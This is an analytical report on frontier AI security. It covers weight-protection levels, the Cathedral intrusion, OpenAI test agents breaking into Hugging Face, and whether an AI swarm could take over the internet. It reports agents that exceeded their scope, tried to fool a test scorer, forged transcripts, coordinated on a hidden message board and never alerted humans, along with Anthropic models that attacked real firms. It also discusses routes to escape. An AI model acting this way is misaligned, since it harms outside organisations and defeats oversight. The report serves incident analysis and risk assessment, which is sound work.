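Google argues that the groups who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. This is persuasive only if whoever steals the model is also the one who uses it. A state agency could steal the model and then lose control of its copy, or a disgruntled employee could publish it, and the less skilled groups would get it without hacking anyone. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states may want the model, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and judges that higher security would harm innovation too much.

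GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated SL4 as a recommendation for the industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause, careless ones will determine how fast development moves.

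That argument is reasonable when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can choose the least protected one. It is much weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because only that company's security then protects the best model. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising to hold itself to a standard close to its industry recommendations if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Google can also accept a lower level of security if other companies apply the same level to similar models. If each company only matches its rivals' security, the whole industry could stay below the level that both Anthropic and Google recommend.

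### Who does the grading

RAND did not intend its lists of safeguards to be a compliance standard. Google adopts the goals of each level but not the specific safeguards, so its engineers can use better methods than RAND knew of in 2024. This also makes the rating hard to check, because an outsider can verify that a company has an insider threat programme but not that its security is "generally aligned" with SL3. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

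Anthropic calls its current set of protections ASL-3, but despite the similar names, meeting ASL-3 does not establish that a company meets RAND's SL3. Insiders are one of the main threats that SL3 addresses. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the weights are safe.

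Most estimates of the companies' actual levels have come from outsiders. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a specialist working on SL5 said that companies did not publish their levels. The speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that the same reviews placed both companies below SL3. The difference matters because a company just below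 SL3 may not reliably keep out a crime syndicate. Either way, both companies would be at least one level short of what Anthropic and Google recommend for models that can automate AI research.

### Building towards level 5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes the group as a collaboration between AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security experts. IST hosts the group and also ran the survey of national security practitioners.

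The task force published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who have years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They thank Anthropic's deputy CISO, OpenAI's CISO and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The June update, also called *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to NIST's catalogue.

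The draft concentrates on things a company must order or build years ahead. The weights would sit in "enclaves", each within a single building, on a network with no connection to the internet. Staff could run only tested and signed code there. A physical limit on bandwidth would slow any theft even if every other defence failed, and anyone who needed to move more data would have to carry it out on encrypted drives. The bandwidth limit could rule out training one model across distant sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying the updates between sites on drives once a day.

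Some of the parts the draft calls for do not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to protect their memory, while the draft would have the AI chip do this itself. The task force also doesn't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. The draft covers theft by people and leaves to later versions any specific defences against a model that tries to copy itself out.

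*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that private companies will not reach SL5 alone, because each extra layer of protection costs them more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes a similar case for a national programme. Nevo also led the RAND study, so the two works are not independent opinions. The task force has the more modest aim of enabling companies to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would still leave a model exposed if they decided too late.

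### What a rating leaves out

A security level covers only part of risk as NIST defines it. It roughly indicates whether an attempted theft would succeed, but not how often anyone will try or how much harm would follow. The same rating is compatible with very different outcomes. A state might use a stolen model quietly for espionage or research, a gang might sell access to it, or an activist might publish it.

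RAND's scores also describe attackers as they were in 2024. The grades depend on attackers' skill and resources, which AI can partly replace. The amateur in Addis Ababa had few resources but breached at least 14 companies with commercial AI tools. RAND warned that the scores could change substantially. A company that has kept the same defences since 2024 may now be less secure than its rating implies.

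The scale also leaves out people who misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor. The group reportedly gave the model only harmless tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. Anthropic could still have cut off the group's access, which would not be possible if someone had stolen the weights.

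### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages among the data they reached.

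Cathedral presented its findings as a matter of national security. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. It said the agents reached limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

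Anthropic and Cathedral both have reasons to favour their own version. Anthropic needs customers to trust it, and Cathedral, a security startup, gains from a famous victim. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Cathedral as linked to DOGE, the government cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led. Musk also controls a rival AI company. But the two sides agree on the main facts and mostly dispute what those facts mean.

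RAND counts an attack as a success only if it brings the thief closer to the weights. Salaries and private messages could do that indirectly, since a spy could use them to choose an employee to bribe or impersonate. The intrusion also came through suppliers, one of RAND's nine categories, and under SL3 suppliers' security should match the company's own. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connections between outside applications and corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone. The intrusion is therefore good evidence of a weakness that many companies share, but we can infer little from it about the defences around the weights, which Cathedral's agents are not known to have tested. RAND's SL4 includes a more direct test, in which people and automated tools repeatedly try to get the weights out.

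## Investigating AI agents that attacked real organisations

Cathedral deliberately aimed its agents at Anthropic. In 2026 several AI developers and a government institute found that agents they were only testing had attacked outside organisations without being told to. These cases gave security practitioners a record of real events, which surveys and loss models lack. An incident investigator preserves the logs, builds a timeline, establishes the cause and measures the damage. To assess catastrophic risk, the investigator must also ask what a more capable system would have done in the same position.

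### Two companies investigate one attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had moved through its internal systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose it was. Staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

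OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity linked to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, which OpenAI's agents had carried out. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

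The timeline that OpenAI later published goes back to May and includes several missed warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on an internal service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | An alert went off, but on-call staff let the test continue |
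| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 13–19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July started the main investigation |

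OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The rebuild happened to erase the board, and agents set up a new one within two days of the tests resuming.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free API credits to have OpenAI's models read the records.

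They found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

These counts depend on how complete the records were. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of it. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages,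 the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely author. They estimated their final coverage at a little over 90 percent.

The transcripts did not include times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. The median error across about 139,000 trials was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours.

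On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had tampered with the evidence, leaving false records of what an agent had done in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small tests of the technique, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing the record of its past actions, though a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts, or if OpenAI missed these cases.

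The investigators could not read everything themselves in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

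### Why the agents did it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

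Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. News reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

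OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlapped. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check the AI's labels in detail. If the investigators' reading is right, better protection of the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

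The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. A few refused. One agent had helped break into Hugging Face but vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

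OpenAI traces some of these habits to training. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Training had rewarded some of them for succeeding by doing so. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run.

### The damage and the bill

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for its cloud, messaging and other systems. They went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further. OpenAI also acknowledged limited use of four accounts on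 outside services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

OpenAI's investigators used AI to scan more than 7 billion logs, which took 3 million hours of processor time. Three infrastructure experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that this cost between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. Some of that may not be new spending, because OpenAI could have diverted processors from research. The estimate also excludes staff time, Hugging Face's costs and the cost of delay. OpenAI paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power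 to build defences. He was requesting a remedy, so the figure does not measure the loss.

Even $15 million is only 1.5 percent of the billion-dollar threshold in California's law, and none of the accounts mentions a death or injury, so the incident was far from a catastrophe. It matters to assessors because it provides evidence about steps that a catastrophe might also involve, such as escaping containment, cooperating without permission and going unnoticed.

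### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. The agents were instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

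The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including one at a security company. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
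- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It is cautiously optimistic because the newest model decided to stop, but acknowledges that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two victims it had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

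The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also disclosed an incident involving agents that were being tested. OpenAI said this incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### What outsiders could check

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Critics also wanted details of the techniques and the grounds for blaming China. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted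 that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes invented credentials and overstated its findings. Without technical traces or a named victim, outsiders could not test the 80 to 90 percent figure.

The Hugging Face case has much better support, because the victim published its account before anyone knew who the attacker was. The main disclosures still differ in what they let a reader check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. The table also includes the report by Wijk and colleagues and Anthropic's account of its own incidents:

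| Account | Evidence it offers | Who set the limits | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, post-mortem of 29 July | Code and records from its own systems | Hugging Face | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| OpenAI, 37 pages | Mostly text, with a technical timeline | OpenAI | The exact prompt |
| Wijk and colleagues, 91 pages | Agents' messages and samples of their reasoning | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |
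| Anthropic | A narrative of each incident | Anthropic | An outside review, which it was still arranging with METR |

Wijk and colleagues were partly independent of OpenAI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had publicly posted 13 points for OpenAI to explore, including whether the models had colluded. He then helped to answer that question. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

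The agreed scope left out the human decisions. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blog post, criticises OpenAI's report for showing little self-reflection about its decision-making and safety culture. That criticism is fair. One of the most useful things another company could learn from the incident is why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the only available explanation comes from OpenAI. In September, researchers at Parse provided a further check by publishing their own technical reconstruction. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said the reconstruction was consistent with activity already under investigation.

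### Safeguards, tests or models

Many security professionals would call the OpenAI incident a failure of known safeguards. Delangue described constant monitoring of agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June responders linked an alert to agents using an improvised message board but saw no need to stop the test.

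Poorly specified tests best explain most of what happened at Anthropic, where the instructions were false and set no limits on where to search. They explain less of what happened at OpenAI, where impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat but the instructions clearly told them to use only the specified flaw. The behaviour also began outside hacking tests. In May, an agent that could not open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to break through its restrictions to get them. Ordinary work often involves missing files and impossible requests, so removing the broken tasks from ExploitGym would not solve the problem.

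The remaining explanation is that the models are hard to control. Support comes from the OpenAI agents that continued after recognising that they were out of bounds, and from Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. OpenAI partly accepts this explanation. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as intended) as of security.

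The best evidence against this explanation comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave models the software and standing instructions that its customers' versions use, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. That is a large effect for an easy measure. But if a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Seven agents might never have formed a working group, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can't rely on instructions alone.

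The evidence from OpenAI fits all three explanations. Impossible tasks gave the agents a motive, the models chose to cross a line that many of them had recognised, and a lack of monitoring let them continue for days. Fixing any one of these would probably have made the attack smaller, which supports layering controls rather than treating the problem as solved once monitoring is in place.

### With a more capable system

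As far as anyone has established, OpenAI did not end the attack deliberately. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI learned of its own role a week later.

An assessor can change one of these facts at a time and consider how the outcome might have differed. If the coordinators had kept running and the victim had been a hospital with nobody watching its alerts over the weekend, the same agents could have had administrator access for days without being any more capable. Stopping them might not have ended the danger. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of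 OpenAI's internal service.

A more capable agent would not necessarily have made this attack worse. It might have tested its belief about the scorer, discovered that its flag was enough, and had no reason to attack anyone. It might also have forged its transcripts well enough to hide the whole episode. The investigation cannot show which is more likely, because its scope excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and nobody outside OpenAI could question the main model. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extrapolated from it to agents that could take over the internet. That extrapolation needs evidence about how far such agents could spread and how long they could survive once defenders were looking for them. The Hugging Face attack provides little evidence about either, since it lasted three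 days and had one main victim.

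## Testing the claim that AI agents could take over the internet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that a far larger disaster could be only months away. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down, and by the next day security practitioners were disputing one sentence in it.

### What Amodei wrote

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large group of hijacked devices under one controller). He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more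 powerful without guardrails.

He described what a swarm could do, gave no probability, and limited the claim to cases where both conditions hold. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so the absence of such a botnet in late 2026 is not evidence against his claim. Some news reports changed the claim. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) shortened the period to half a year, and *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reduced the damage to billions.

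Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen, as Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, pointed out. A security analyst would therefore start by working out what the swarm would have to do:

1. Break into an enormous variety of devices and networks.
2. Spread faster than people can clean up.
3. Stay hidden, or survive attempts to remove it.
4. Pay for or steal enough computing power to keep the agents running.
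5. Withstand a joint response by security companies, network operators and police.

### Three earlier outbreaks

Nobody has taken over the internet, but self-spreading programs have caused widespread disruption several times. Three of the best-known cases illustrate the scale.

| Outbreak | How it got in | Spread | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Flaws in Unix software and guessed passwords | About 6,000 computers in a day, a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million | Days |
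| Mirai, 2016 | Factory-set passwords on cameras, routers and video recorders | Nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours, about 600,000 at its peak | Major websites unreachable for most of a day | Websites returned the same day, but many devices stayed infected |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then a Windows flaw and stolen passwords | More than 60 countries, mostly within a day | About $10 billion | Ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |

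The damage figures are rough. The $10 billion is a White House estimate, and the range for the Morris worm comes from the US government's audit office.

The Morris worm reached the largest share of the internet, but only about 60,000 computers were connected at the time, and it could infect just two types of machine. Its author, a graduate student, had not meant to cause damage, but the worm kept copying itself onto computers it had already infected until they slowed to a halt.

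Mirai came closest to what Amodei describes, because its controllers could command hundreds of thousands of devices at once. In October 2016 attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable. Even at its peak, Mirai controlled a tiny fraction of one percent of the devices online.

NotPetya did by far the most damage, but it scrambled the computers it reached, so its makers could not control them afterward. An attacker who wants a lasting botnet has to keep the hijacked machines working. Damage in the "hundreds of billions" of dollars would be at least $200 billion, or 20 times the damage NotPetya caused.

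### Breaking in and staying in

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the broadest objection, calling the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) reports his argument that nobody has credibly explained how one swarm could break into, and keep control of, so many kinds of infrastructure, operating systems and security products. Martin also says the scenario leaves out three decades of defences: divided networks, monitoring, protective software on individual computers, filters against floods of traffic, incident response and joint operations against botnets.

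His point about variety is weaker than it would have been in 2016. Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, so a capable swarm might not need human specialists for each kind of target. But a flaw doesn't guarantee access, because the owner may have patched it, other defences may protect the machine, or the attack may fail. To take over the "entire" internet, the swarm would have to succeed against the best-defended networks as well as the neglected ones.

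A simple model of epidemics shows what the word "persistent" requires. Suppose each infected device would infect *b* others a day if every device it tried were still vulnerable and uninfected. Suppose also that defenders clean a share *c* of the infected devices each day but leave the underlying flaw in place. If *b* is larger than *c*, the botnet settles at this level:

Infected share of the vulnerable devices = 1 − c/b

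With *b* at 2 and *c* at 0.5, the botnet keeps 75 percent of the vulnerable devices indefinitely. Mirai behaved roughly this way. Restarting an infected camera erased the malware, but another infected device could reinfect it within minutes unless the owner had changed the password. If defenders fix the flaw each time they clean a device, the number of vulnerable devices falls and the botnet eventually dies out.

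An AI swarm that kept finding new flaws could reinfect devices that their owners had already repaired, which the three programs in the table could not do by themselves. Defenders would then have to patch flaws faster than the swarm found them. This is the strongest technical argument for taking Amodei's worry seriously, although the formula gives a share of the vulnerable devices, not of the whole internet.

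A botnet of that size could not stay hidden for long, so it would have to survive discovery. Even if the chance that someone notices the malware on any one device were only one in a million per day, the chance that someone notices it on at least one of 600,000 infected devices would be about 45 percent on the first day and more than 98 percent within a week.

Past responses to botnets have had mixed results. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of them years later, but most of those infections were of little use because a group of companies and internet authorities had blocked the web addresses its controllers relied on. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that spread by email, but it was active again by November. A swarm of AI agents might rebuild a botnet like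 Emotet in hours instead of ten months, though nobody has tested this against defenders trying to stop it.

Martin's list describes defences as they should work, but often they don't, as OpenAI's unused monitors show. Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water utilities can take years to patch software and build defences. These gaps would help a swarm build a very large botnet, but would not get it into networks whose defences work. Martin's objection therefore refutes the claim that agents could take over the entire internet, but it doesn't establish how much of the badly defended part a swarm could hold.

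His argument is weaker if he is using the missing mechanism to show that the event cannot happen. In the spring of 2026, few people could have explained how hundreds of test agents would organise an attack on another company through an improvised message board. A missing explanation is still a good reason to give a warning less weight, particularly when its author wants governments to act on it.

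### Where the AI would run

Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run in the wild, because the machines they need are in effect supercomputers and exist almost only in data centres. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) contrasts this with what Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, had told CBS News: that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait's remark is a strong answer to Coxon, but Amodei makes a different claim.

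Some arithmetic supports Tait. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, they fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and running the model takes more. A hijacked security camera typically has less than a thousandth of the memory of one H100. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host the current leading models, and he thinks a takeover is unlikely soon.

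But a botnet does not need an AI model on every device. The hijacked cameras and routers could run ordinary malware while agents in a few data centres found new flaws and sent out instructions. Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Once built, such a worm presumably needs no AI to spread. Ortutay describes the feared botnet as a network of AI bots linked by malware, and Tait's objection would nearly rule that out. For a conventional botnet directed by AI, the objection means only that the agents would have to work from a limited number of places.

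Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that supported IST's survey, suggests that an agent could rent processors from a cloud company and run where its developer cannot switch it off. It could then get money, for instance in Bitcoin, or break into more hardware. To run on rented processors, the agent would need a copy of the weights, so this route works only if the developer fails to protect them or the agent uses an open-weight model. The July incident suggests a more direct route, because the agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster were already inside a data centre with the right machines.

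Smaller models would be easier to move and hide. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that the company has seen attackers switch to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. But a model that fits on a few stolen processors will usually be less capable than one that fills a rack of servers, and Amodei's scenario requires a swarm more capable than the one in July. Smaller models may reach that level later. Amodei allowed 6 to 12 months for the necessary progress, and the hardware argument does not establish how much a given chip will be able to do by then.

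### The cost of a botnet that has to think

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute chose the internet botnet as the first disaster scenario for investigators to examine. He objects that AI agents would cost an attacker money because they use computing power for every decision, whereas the cameras and video recorders in the Mirai botnet cost the attacker nothing to run. Lee points out that an attacker who uses a commercial model depends on a metered and logged account that the provider can close, while one who uses an open-weight model has to supply the processors and electricity. He told Axios that either way this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

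The strength of Lee's objection depends on how often the agents have to call the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the newer version of Mythos took over a simulated company network for roughly $4,200 to $21,000 per success. At those prices, taking over 100,000 different company networks one at a time would cost between $420 million and $2.1 billion. But if a million identical routers share one flaw, agents can find it once and ordinary code can then exploit it on all of them at almost no cost. Lee's objection is therefore strongest against the "entire internet" part of the claim, because each additional kind of system adds to the cost. It is much weaker against an attack on a single widely used product.

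A state could afford $2 billion, but a misaligned swarm would have to steal its budget, which may be easier than Lee implies. According to The Register, an attacker stole a key to METR's account with an AI provider and used $600,000 worth of credits. The usage was metered, but nobody was checking the meter, so the theft went unnoticed for weeks (report linked in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, a satirical newsletter by Ciaran Martin, 2026).

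Suppose one copy of the two-terabyte model needs four servers with eight chips each, and each chip rents for $3 an hour, for a total of $96 an hour. The $600,000 would then keep one copy running for about 260 days, which would be useful to a swarm because one copy can serve many agents at once. Running thousands of copies would cost far more and be much easier for a cloud company to notice. Computing costs would therefore limit the speed and size of a takeover more than they would limit a small group of agents directing a conventional botnet.

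Lee also distinguishes attackers by how much they need secrecy. Ransomware gangs care little about being seen, but spies who want years of access depend on staying hidden, and he doubts that anyone would entrust such a mission to an AI agent. This is a sound prediction about human attackers' choices, but it applies less well to Amodei's swarm, which would act without anyone having chosen to use it.

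### Hacking a machine and controlling it

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, told CyberScoop that people jump from an AI that can hack everything to an AI that controls everything, and then to human extinction. He calls this "magical thinking". Amodei's claim stops well short of extinction, so only the objection to the first jump applies to it.

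Guerrero-Saade is largely right about that leap. Someone who breaks into a power company's office computers may still be unable to operate its generators, which often run on separate systems with their own safety equipment. Even on an ordinary server, an intruder can lose access when staff change a password or restore the machine from a backup. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the mobile security company iVerify, asked what "take over" would mean. It could mean that agents control most devices, that they can disrupt most online services, or that no one can remove them. These would require very different abilities and cause very different amounts of harm.

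The objection is less reassuring about damage, which attackers can cause without keeping control. The NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion in losses, though its makers controlled nothing afterwards. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, with no attacker involved. A swarm of agents that got into a supplier like that could do enormous harm within hours, even if engineers removed it the next day.

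### Practitioners who took the warning more seriously

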